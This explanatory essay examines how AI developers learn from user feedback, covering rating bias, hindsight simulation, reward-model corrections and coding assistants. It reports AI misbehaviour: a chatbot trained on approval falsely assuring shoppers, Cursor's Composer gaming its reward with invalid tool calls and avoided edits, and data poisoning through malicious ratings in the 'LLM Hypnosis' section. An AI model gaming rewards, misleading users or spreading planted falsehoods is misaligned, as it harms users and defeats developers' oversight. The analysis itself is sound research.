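Following an AI's advice takes more effort than pressing a feedback button and happens later, but it may not give developers a better measure of benefit. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

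General well-being is a crude measure of a single conversation's effect. Someone may have settled a dispute with her manager without feeling happier overall. Reports of following advice are also imprecise, since 59.5% of the control group said they had followed advice from a chat about hobbies. The early and late measures did agree in one comparison, though. When the model had access to personal details, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being than those who got advice without personalisation. Whether the early measure can be trusted seems to depend on what raised it.

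### Ratings of Claude before and after the consequences

*Who's in Charge?*, the study in which risky conversations with Claude drew more thumbs-up than average, offers evidence from ordinary use. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

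A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, or how likely a conversation was to have one of these effects, on a scale from none to severe. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the levels after a smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations. In a validation test, over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's.

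Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The figure was about 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. An average approval rate across all conversations therefore mostly reflects those where this problem is rare.

In the separate sample of rated conversations, the higher approval appeared for all three risks and in every subject area, so people's generosity in rating personal conversations does not fully explain it. The paper charts the rates but does not give exact percentages.

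Timing may help explain why ratings were low after people acted against their values but high after they adopted false beliefs. Some users sent a romantic interest or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to the conversation to say they "regretted it instantly". By then they could judge the message by the response it had received. A person who comes to believe that her colleagues are spying on her gets no such response. She may lose friends over the belief and still not connect the loss with Claude.

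The contrast results partly from the measurement method, which counted expressions of regret among the signs of a harmful action. People who regret something months later and never tell Claude do not appear in the data. The researchers therefore regard their estimates of actual harm as lower bounds (0.048% of ordinary conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions).

### Would a better reward model avoid the problem?

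The researchers then tested whether a conventional reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would do better than raw approval. They selected 360 invented prompts that were likely to draw disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The reward model picked the best from a growing number of these replies, and the researchers tracked how often its pick was disempowering.

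More selection made little difference in either direction. If half of the candidates were disempowering, a reward model that always ranked such replies below the others would select one from a set of eight only 0.4% of the time, when all eight were disempowering ($0.5^8 \approx 0.004$). The real reward model's selections were closer to what would be expected if its scores were unrelated to disempowerment.

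This result only partly supports the middle view. A reward based on more carefully controlled judgments seems to remove the incentive for disempowering replies that users' ratings might create, but it does not discourage such replies. Developers would have to train the reward model to do that. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

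### Rating in hindsight

If the problem is that people rate too early, they could rate later. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a 2025 paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues, proposes simulating the outcome instead of waiting for it. After a conversation, a model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out, before an evaluator judges the assistant.

The reasoning rests on a difference between two estimates of how well things will go. Let $U(s, z)$ be the benefit to a user who comes away from the conversation in state of mind $z$, when the facts of the world are $s$. The two estimates are

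$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s, z)]$$

In the first, the facts come from the user's own beliefs $b$, which the conversation may have changed. In the second, they come from a simulator $P$ that does not take the conversation as input. The assistant can still influence what the user decides to do, but it can no longer raise its score by making her too optimistic about the result.

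Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has a 20% chance of having it. A suitable television is worth 0.8 to her and an unsuitable one −1. The chatbot assures her that it has 8K, so she becomes 90% confident and buys it. An immediate rating reflects an expected value of $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.62$. A simulator using the true odds gives an expected value of $0.2 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.64$. If the chatbot had told her that the resolution was uncertain, she would have bought nothing, for a value of 0. Immediate ratings therefore rank the false assurance above the admission of uncertainty, and ratings in hindsight reverse that order.

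Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advised simulated customers on products, restaurants and courses. Only the chatbots could see each option's features. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. Buying nothing scored 0, and a purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

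When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings of its shopping advice, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. When it was trained on ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and true value rose together. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. After training on hindsight ratings, it said that none of the televisions had it.

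The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on each kind of rating. The participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | True value | Regret rate |
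|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome was known, the two chatbots received similar ratings, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. Immediate ratings correlated with true value for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This is roughly what we would expect if training on approval had taught the chatbot to please customers in ways unrelated to serving them.

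The consequences in this experiment are unusually easy to simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution can be looked up in a table, and participants learned the answer within the same session. Whether a woman should confront her sister can't be looked up. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

They also argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a user's, because the assistant's words can't influence them. This is true of any single mistake, but an inaccurate simulator can still train the assistant to give bad advice. In the television example, a simulator that put the chance of 8K at 60% would value the purchase at 0.08 and reward the false assurance, as would one with any estimate above about 56%. The assistant also influences what users do, so training could lead it to recommend whatever the simulator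 overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicted that most confrontations between sisters end well, the assistant would learn to recommend confrontation. Simulated hindsight removes the incentive to mislead the rater about the outcome, but the quality of the advice still depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### Waiting for the real outcome

Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they are hard to collect. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, notes that longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and difficult to turn into the frequent signals that training needs. By the time an outcome arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

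Advertisers have worked on a similar problem for years, and *DMRL* (2026) reviews their methods. A customer who will buy next week looks today like one who isn't interested, so a system that learns too soon wrongly records a failure. Some methods correct for the expected delay. Others predict the later outcome from early behaviour, using past cases in which both are known.

An AI company could do something similar by following a sample of users for several months and training a model to predict how they fared from what they did in the first few days. It could then use the model's predictions for everyone else. But the relationship between early behavior and later outcomes might change once the company trained its AI on those predictions, just as the correlation of 0.6 stops being a reliable guide when an AI learns to flatter. The company would have to keep following new users to check whether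 the predictions still held.

AI systems may learn slowly even from perfectly measured outcomes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies agents that run simulated businesses, where the results of a decision appear only later. The simulation can run four times from the same morning with the same random events, so differences in the results come from the agent's decisions. Few companies could repeat a real user's situation even once. Even in the simulation, if all four attempts fail, a reward that records only success or failure gives the agent nothing to learn from. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, all four attempts would fail in about 81% of groups ($0.95^4 \approx 0.81$).

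Participants also become harder to reach over time. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of theirs for two to three weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 (37%) responded. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people, although an observational study cannot rule out that people who were becoming lonelier turned to chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but nobody knows how the other 743 people were doing.

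## Whose feedback is missing, and can the gap be corrected?

Researchers who resurvey people a year later at least know how many didn't answer. A developer who collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings knows much less, because nobody asked most users for an opinion. A user who says nothing may be satisfied, indifferent, busy or already trying another product. If silent users had the same experiences as those who respond, their silence would only make the dataset smaller. Otherwise, collecting more ratings repeats the same error, as more experience did for the manager who never saw how rejected applicants would have performed.

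### How many people respond

Only 3.89% of more than a million ChatGPT conversations contained any user feedback, according to Adobe's *Feedback by design* (2026), a company blog post summarising research by Adobe and Johns Hopkins University. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, give the figure as 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations and credit it to the WildFeedback dataset.

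Shi and colleagues, who built that dataset, counted 5,447 conversations in which a user expressed satisfaction and 13,582 in which a user expressed dissatisfaction. The total, which counts a conversation twice if it contains both reactions, is 12.8% of the conversations with more than one exchange, or 1.9% of all 1.02 million conversations. Neither percentage matches the one in the blog post.

Researchers who define feedback more broadly find much more of it. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223, or 35%. But in 61 of the 101 pieces of feedback, the user was rephrasing a request or asking about something the answer had left out, and only nine pieces were positive.

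An automatic search of 334,319 conversations also found feedback in about 35% of them. That agreement is only limited reassurance because, in a test, just 43% of what the search flagged matched the human labels, and the search missed 42% of the feedback that people had found.

Liu and colleagues used the same categories to label every follow-up message in 34 random WildChat conversations. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages, and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Shi and colleagues also used WildChat, so the rate of feedback in the same collection can be modest or close to universal, depending on whether a renewed request counts as feedback.

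People use buttons far less: only about one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant gets a heart.

### Who responds, and why others don't

Users have more reason to complain than to give thanks, because correcting an assistant may get them a better answer and praising it gets them nothing. In the automatic search by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, negative feedback was about 15 times as common as positive feedback.

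Users still don't comment on many failures. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of negative feedback. Even if each case concerned a different error, users gave no negative feedback on about three quarters of the errors.

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving good feedback. Assistants lose track of what users have already told them. Users can't tell whether an assistant has understood a correction, they struggle to put a problem into words, or they decide that a detailed explanation isn't worth typing. According to Adobe, these barriers push people towards "abandonment or acceptance". Users who do either leave no rating in the log.

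The researchers then built an interface that lets users comment on particular passages and compare versions side by side. In a trial with 20 people, the share of feedback that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% with ChatGPT to 58%, and the share that gave the assistant something to act on rose from 66% to 91%. Participants found the interface more mentally demanding, and people in a trial have more reason to persist than people at home. Still, the result suggests that users' silence depends partly on product design, so it is a poor measure of satisfaction.

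Much less is known about who uses the feedback buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about their feedback habits. About 78% were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. But the researchers recruited them through social media, forums for AI developers and a paid survey site, so these figures may reflect the recruitment methods more than the makeup of people who rate ChatGPT. Cooper and Zafiroglu also warn that people with limited digital skills or access may be underrepresented in the feedback.

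The people who give praise also differ from one service to another. Liu and colleagues found that praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests on WildChat, which people used for everyday tasks, but followed the lowest-quality requests on LMSYS, where people test chatbots. Many of those low-quality requests were attempts to get around safety rules. A developer who used the same rule for interpreting praise on both services would reward different behaviour on each.

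### How silence distorts an average

Suppose that an assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 700 are good. Users rate 2% of the good replies and 10% of the bad ones, and they always judge correctly. The developer receives 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Only 32% of the ratings are positive, although 70% of the replies are good. The odds show where the error comes from:

$$\frac{14}{30} = \frac{700}{300} \times \frac{0.02}{0.10}$$

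Good replies outnumber bad ones 7 to 3, but bad replies are five times as likely to be rated. Even with a million replies, which would give the developer 44,000 ratings, only 32% of the ratings would be positive.

This bias does less damage to some comparisons. If a new version gives 800 good replies and the response rates stay the same, the developer gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The positive share rises to 44%, which correctly indicates an improvement. A reward model trained on the ratings could still rank replies correctly, because the odds for every reply would be too low by the same factor.

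The comparison fails when the new version changes who responds. Suppose it gives the same share of good replies as the old one, but its friendlier tone leads satisfied users to rate 3% of those replies instead of 2%. The developer gets 21 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, or 41% positive, and an A/B test would wrongly record a large improvement. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because similar groups of users can still respond to different models at different rates.

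### Weighting the ratings

Statisticians have a standard correction for unequal response rates, called inverse-probability weighting. Each rating counts in proportion to one divided by its chance of being given. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let $p_i$ be the chance that a user would rate reply $i$. The estimated share of good replies, summed over the rated ones, is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1 / p_i}$$

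Each thumbs-up in the example has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and each thumbs-down has a weight of 1/0.10 = 10. The 14 thumbs-up therefore represent 700 good replies and the 30 thumbs-down represent 300 bad ones, which restores the correct figure of 70%. The estimate is noisy because one extra thumbs-up counts as 50 good replies. With only 44 ratings, its standard error is about 7 percentage points.

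When too few young people answer a survey, pollsters can correct for it with similar weights because they know from a census how many young people there are. A developer can likewise correct for the subject of a conversation or the type of device, because the logs record these for both rated and unrated replies. But in the example, the chance of a rating depends on whether the reply was good, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

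A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how many replies were good. Users would give the same 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down if only 300 of the 1,000 replies were good and they rated 4.7% of the good ones and 4.3% of the bad ones, or if 900 were good and they rated 1.6% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A developer who assumes the wrong rates will get the wrong number of good replies and won't be able to detect the mistake from the data.

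*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) studies this problem for implicit signals such as copying a reply. Users presumably copy only good replies, but they may not copy every good reply. They often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy part of a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

The ImplicitRM method estimates both the chance that a user likes a reply and the chance that she would act on her opinion. Suppose these are 60% and 50%. She would then copy 30% of such replies and like another 30% without copying them. Since 70% go uncopied, an uncopied reply has a 30/70, or 43%, chance of being one she liked. ImplicitRM trains the reward model to treat it as 43% positive instead of as a rejection.

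The researchers tested ImplicitRM by hiding labels in three public datasets of ratings. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they treated silence as rejection, $R^2$ was 0.12 on HelpSteer, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Adding inverse-probability weights, the standard correction, changed these to 0.06, 0.15 and 0.59, so it reduced accuracy on HelpSteer. ImplicitRM reached 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79.

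These are substantial gains, but the researchers created the gaps in the feedback themselves and did not test the method on real users' behaviour. Their proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of liking and acting are correct. A 10% copying rate could mean that everyone liked the reply and a tenth of them copied it, or that a fifth liked it and half of those copied it. Copying data can't show which is true without further assumptions.

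### Asking a random sample

A developer can get the missing information by choosing replies at random and asking the users who received them for a rating. If the developer asks 100 users and all of them answer, about 70 will approve, and the estimated approval rate will have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Those 100 answers would measure average quality far better than the 44,000 volunteered ratings, which miss the true figure by 38 points.

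In practice, some people will decline. Suppose 40% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied ones answer. Out of 1,000 requests, the developer gets 280 positive answers and 180 negative ones, or 61% positive. That is still below the true rate of 70%, but much closer, because the two response rates differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 5.

A higher response rate also limits how wrong the result can be. The 540 people who declined could all have been satisfied or all dissatisfied, so the true share must lie between 28% and 82%. With volunteered ratings alone, 956 of the 1,000 opinions are missing, and the true share could be from 1.4% to 97%. If 90% of people answered, the range would be 10 points wide.

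The sample can also make the volunteered ratings more useful. Some of the people asked will already have pressed a button unprompted. The developer can compare how often satisfied and dissatisfied users did so, and use those rates to weight the volunteered ratings. This takes a fairly large sample, since even 10,000 replies would include only about 140 volunteered thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down. The developer would also have to repeat the sampling when a new version or a redesigned button changed people's rating habits. Requests for ratings can also disrupt what the user is doing, as Liu and colleagues note.

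People who have left are harder to reach. Imagine that 100 people try an assistant. Half find it useless and leave after two messages, while the other half like it and send 50 messages each. About 96% of the replies in a random sample would come from conversations with satisfied users, although half of the people were disappointed. To avoid this, the developer would have to sample from everyone who signed up in a given week, instead of sampling replies, and write to those who had left. Otherwise the hot stove effect applies, because the people who could show that an early failure has been fixed no longer use the product.

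Even a perfect random sample can't reveal mistakes that users don't notice.

### Correcting wrong labels with a few clean ones

A developer can correct errors in the ratings themselves by paying experts to check a small number of cases and using the results to correct the rest. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when some ratings are more reliable than others. For example, people will mostly agree that a reply is bad if it schedules a meeting for the wrong hour, but they will disagree more about whether a distressed person needed practical advice or sympathy.

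For each reply $x$, CleanRM estimates two error rates. The chance that a good reply gets a negative label is $\mu(x)$, and the chance that a bad reply gets a positive one is $\nu(x)$. If the observed label $r$ is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the corrected label is

$$\hat{r}^* = \frac{r - \nu(x)}{1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)}$$

Suppose that users reject 30% of good replies of a certain kind and approve 10% of bad ones. A positive label then becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a negative one becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. These values look odd for single replies, but their average over many replies estimates the share that are good. If 70% of such replies are good, users will approve 52% overall, and the average will be 0.52 × 1.5 − 0.48 × 0.17, or about 0.70.

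CleanRM estimates the error rates by comparing the corrected labels with the experts' labels. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Here, the difference between two replies depends on both their content and their labels. Training adjusts the estimated error rates to minimize the total difference between the corrected set and the experts' set. The reward model then trains on the original labels with a loss that uses these rates to cancel the expected effect of the errors.

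Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on the three datasets used for ImplicitRM. They set aside 5% of the training data as clean labels and flipped some of the remaining labels, with different error rates for different replies. The table shows $R^2$ on correctly labelled test data. $R^2$ is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
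|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Same error rate for every reply | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method (TrainRef) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, achieves most of CleanRM's improvement over uncorrected training. Using a single error rate for all replies corrects much less. In tests on UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels levelled off at around 60% of the full clean set, and clean labels helped more when there were more errors. The better reward models also led to safer chat models. On one safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.29 after training with the uncorrected reward model, 0.44 with TrainRef and 0.52 with CleanRM.

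CleanRM corrects wrong labels but does not account for missing ones. Correcting labels when the problem is missing ratings could introduce errors. In the example with 1,000 replies, users judged every reply correctly, but only 32% of their ratings were positive, while experts who checked a random sample would approve 70%. A method that corrected labels to reconcile these averages could estimate that users had rejected more than half of the good replies, when they had rejected none. CleanRM also compares the content of the replies, which should reduce this error, but Pan and colleagues drew their clean and noisy labels from the same pool and did not test the method with different pools.

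The experts also need enough time and evidence to judge correctly, because CleanRM treats their labels as the truth.

### Deciding what a message should teach

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate complaint by applying it too widely. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* presents a method called SLIFT that divides each message into separate points and decides how far each one should apply. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation, then writes that one fact is wrong, the text is too long, a kitchen analogy would help, and she would also like a poem about something else. SLIFT labels the wrong fact and the length as "Fix", because any good answer would have got them right. The analogy is "Spec", an optional improvement, and the poem is "Null", because it is unrelated to the original answer.

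SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same language model. A "generalist" learns the Fix points as part of its normal behaviour, using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' hindsight method. A "specialist" learns from the Spec points whether to leave a finished answer alone or suggest a change. When the model is in use, the specialist doesn't have access to the user's later message, so it has to infer from the request and the answer whether the user wants an optional improvement.

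The researchers trained Ministral3-14B, an open model, on 15,000 examples of real feedback. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose by 3.8 percentage points and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5, while its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. When they trained the specialist without examples of when to leave an answer alone, the IFEval score dropped from 69.7% to 57.6%, well below its level before any training. This suggests that applying one person's wishes to everyone can do more harm than ignoring them.

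In the study, simulated users also gave much cleaner feedback than real users. Another model judged whether each piece of feedback was relevant to the reply, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. In logs from simulated users, 97.0% of the tasks had feedback that met all the criteria, compared with 50.4% in logs from real users. Matching the two sets by type of task and by how easily the answers could be checked changed these figures only slightly, to 96.7% and 54.0%.

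The logs from real users came from the dataset that Peng and colleagues built for WildReward, which excludes messages in which users expressed no clear opinion, so the share of usable feedback must be even lower in unfiltered logs. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably make learning from feedback look easier than it is.

A model can be fairly good at picking out the complaints that should apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini do this, and a human reviewer who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

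When developers train a model only on specific, usable feedback, the messages they discard as too vague are likely to come disproportionately from people who have trouble explaining what went wrong. These people's complaints may be as justified as anyone else's, but the model will learn mostly from users who express themselves well.

### Feedback in bad faith

Unlike the users in the examples so far, some people give feedback they don't mean, and a few of them can have a large effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that people with ordinary access to a model can use ratings to plant false content, which the model then repeats to other users. The effects were measurable with only hundreds of malicious examples, appeared across different subjects, and persisted when the training data also contained honest feedback.

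The experiments show that a few people pressing feedback buttons in contrived conversations can change what the model tells everyone else. As with the gameable users, the number of examples can matter more than their share of the total.

Existing defences, such as the BlenderBot team's classifier for users who goad the chatbot, mostly catch crude abuse. Shi and colleagues removed some conversations with a moderation tool and told the model that wrote their preferred replies to keep those replies safe, but they acknowledge that malicious preferences can still get through. Both kinds of filter would probably miss a false claim made in a polite conversation.

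Random checks by experts can also miss a small attack. If 300 of a million ratings are malicious, a random check of 1,000 ratings has a 74% chance of including none of them ($0.9997^{1000} \approx 0.74$). A developer would do better to look for unusual clusters of ratings on one subject and to limit how much any account or group of linked accounts can contribute.

Soliciting ratings at random would also make an attack harder. If a developer trained only on ratings it had requested, and requested them for 1% of replies, an attacker would need about 30,000 replies to submit 300 ratings. Automated accounts could still generate that many, but the traffic would be easier to notice. Before releasing a new version of the model, the developer could also compare its factual claims with the old version's and check any that had changed against reliable sources. Average approval would do little to reveal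 a planted falsehood, because a model can repeat one about a single subject while its ratings on everything else stay the same.

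## Which feedback channels can be trusted, and for what

A channel free of fake ratings can still mislead a developer if honest users don't know how the work turned out. Before using any channel, a developer can ask four questions about it:

1. Does the person who sends the signal know how the work turned out?
2. Does she send it before or after the outcome?
3. Who stays silent?
4. Can the model raise the signal without doing better work?

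A feedback channel is less trustworthy for every use when the people giving feedback don't know the outcome. Missing feedback is most harmful when the channel is used for measurement, and feedback that can be gamed is most dangerous when it is used as a reward.

### Reactions during a conversation

Users usually give a thumbs-up or heart within seconds, when they know whether they liked the reply but often little else. Still, hearts have some connection with longer-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A 10-point increase in the percentage of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like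 a product may both press more hearts and come back.

Meta tried two weights for hearts as a reward. Even at the lower one, the average helpfulness score fell by 4%, while hearts rose by 9.7%. The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor to check releases only alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

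When a user picks the better of two replies, her mood and the subject are the same for both, which removes two of the biases that Meta found in thumbs ratings. But she still chooses before acting on either reply, and she may pick the more sympathetic or confident one. Her choices are reasonable evidence about style and length, but much weaker evidence about facts or advice.

A written correction identifies a fault that the user noticed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used a model to label 535,737 exchanges between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. The model was highly confident in its labels for 81.8% of the negative messages and 18.7% of the neutral ones. It also recorded whether each criticism was fair, since people sometimes reject work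 that followed their instructions. An AI system can avoid complaints by hiding its mistakes, so developers should treat complaints as evidence of faults but not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of success.

Regenerating is harder to interpret. A user may ask for another version because the first was wrong, or because she wants five slogans to choose from. Editing is more informative, since the final text shows what she wanted. But people edit only what they care about, so an untouched draft may have needed no changes or may not have mattered to the user.

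A user's leaving can be a bad sign in one product and a good sign in another. Meta's character team treated another message within ten minutes as a good sign. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains that the company counts a conversation with its customer-service agent, Fin, as an "assumed resolution" if the customer leaves without comment and Fin hasn't passed the case to a human. Each rule suits its product, but a lonely person who can't stop chatting and a customer who gives up in disgust would both count as successes. Cognition, which makes coding agents, measured how long trial users took to switch away from its bug-checking agent and used those times to help design the training reward. A user who left quickly might have got her answer or lost patience.

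### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Programmers usually know what they meant to write, can run the result, and have to deal with its problems later. Coding assistants are therefore a promising case for using users' reactions directly as a training reward. They are also the best documented case, although most of the evidence comes from the companies that make them.

Cursor first trained its Tab suggestions this way and now does the same with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version of Composer, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for any loss of ability, and releases the new version. Because the cycle is short, the feedback is on a model close to the current one. Jackson and colleagues say that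 training on reactions to older versions would increase the risk of overoptimization.

In Cursor's A/B test, the improved version's edits stayed in the code slightly more often, users sent slightly fewer dissatisfied messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say whether the model's reward was also based on lasting edits and dissatisfied messages. If it was, the test partly measured what the model had been trained to produce. The shorter delays may also explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

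Composer learned at least two ways to exploit the reward. It reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt scores 0. A real attempt with success chance $p$ scores $2p - 1$ on average, so an invalid call scores better whenever $p$ is below 50%. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

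Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the agent was editing less, and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictors had the opposite fault and scored clarifying questions too low. Both errors came from how the developers assigned credit, which can go wrong even when users judge the work accurately.

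Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder for a model to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, so every exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is convincing for exploits that users or monitoring can detect, which are the only ones Cursor could have published. But Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may stay hidden for years.

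Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That feedback may also be harder to learn from. Writing about a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which steps contributed to the final reward.

### From accepted code to code that lasts

Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, and programmers often change their minds. Users of Ansible Lightspeed, a code-completion service, accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024). The acceptance rate was 49.1% after excluding suggestions they then deleted or heavily edited. About a quarter of the acceptances were therefore poor evidence that the code was useful.

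Acceptance also depends on more than the code. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), the acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 15.4% when suggestions appeared after a fixed delay, and to 18.6% when the delay adapted to the programmer. The three versions ran one after another without random assignment, but the first increase is large. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting more. A model could raise its average acceptance rate simply by making more suggestions to people who accept almost anything.

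GitHub's *The road to better completions* recounts that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that its newer model has a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more retained characters. An early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its code with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

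Whether a programmer accepts a code suggestion can be a better measure of its usefulness than whether it survives in the code. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared Copilot users' behaviour with their survey answers about productivity. Acceptance tracked the answers more closely than survival did, perhaps because a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites it. But the programmers in METR's trial were badly wrong about how much time AI had saved them, so acceptance may partly measure how productive people feel.

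Tencent trains its code-completion model on the code that programmers finally leave in place (Dong, Liang and colleagues, *Echo*, 2026). When a suggestion appears, the system records the code on either side of the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves elsewhere. Another model takes the code that is now between those two sections and trims it to the part that was needed when the suggestion appeared. The completion model learns to imitate that part.

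Over five months, the acceptance rate within Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, but the model's share of all code rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Relative to what programmers wrote themselves, the model's contribution grew by about 14%, while acceptance grew by 39%. The newer model was probably making fewer or shorter suggestions. Programmers may want that, but the acceptance rate alone exaggerates the gain. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the final code may be a stopgap. If a programmer accepts a flawed suggestion without noticing, the model will learn to repeat its own mistake.

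The Qwen Team provides better evidence that programmers' reactions can improve the code itself, because it tested the results automatically. Its baseline model learned to imitate all the assistant's work in the engineers' conversations. Another version used a form of KTO, the method from the experiments with simulated thumbs, to make approved stretches of work more likely and rejected ones less likely. This version scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 54.2% for the baseline. On an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

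Ignoring the rejected work lowered the average over three SWE-bench tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because flawed attempts still contain useful steps. Giving rejected work half weight scored even lower, at 35.1%, while four-fifths weight scored 44.4%, so some of these differences may be noise. The engineers were also experts, and the team trained on a fixed collection of conversations, so the model could not influence later feedback.

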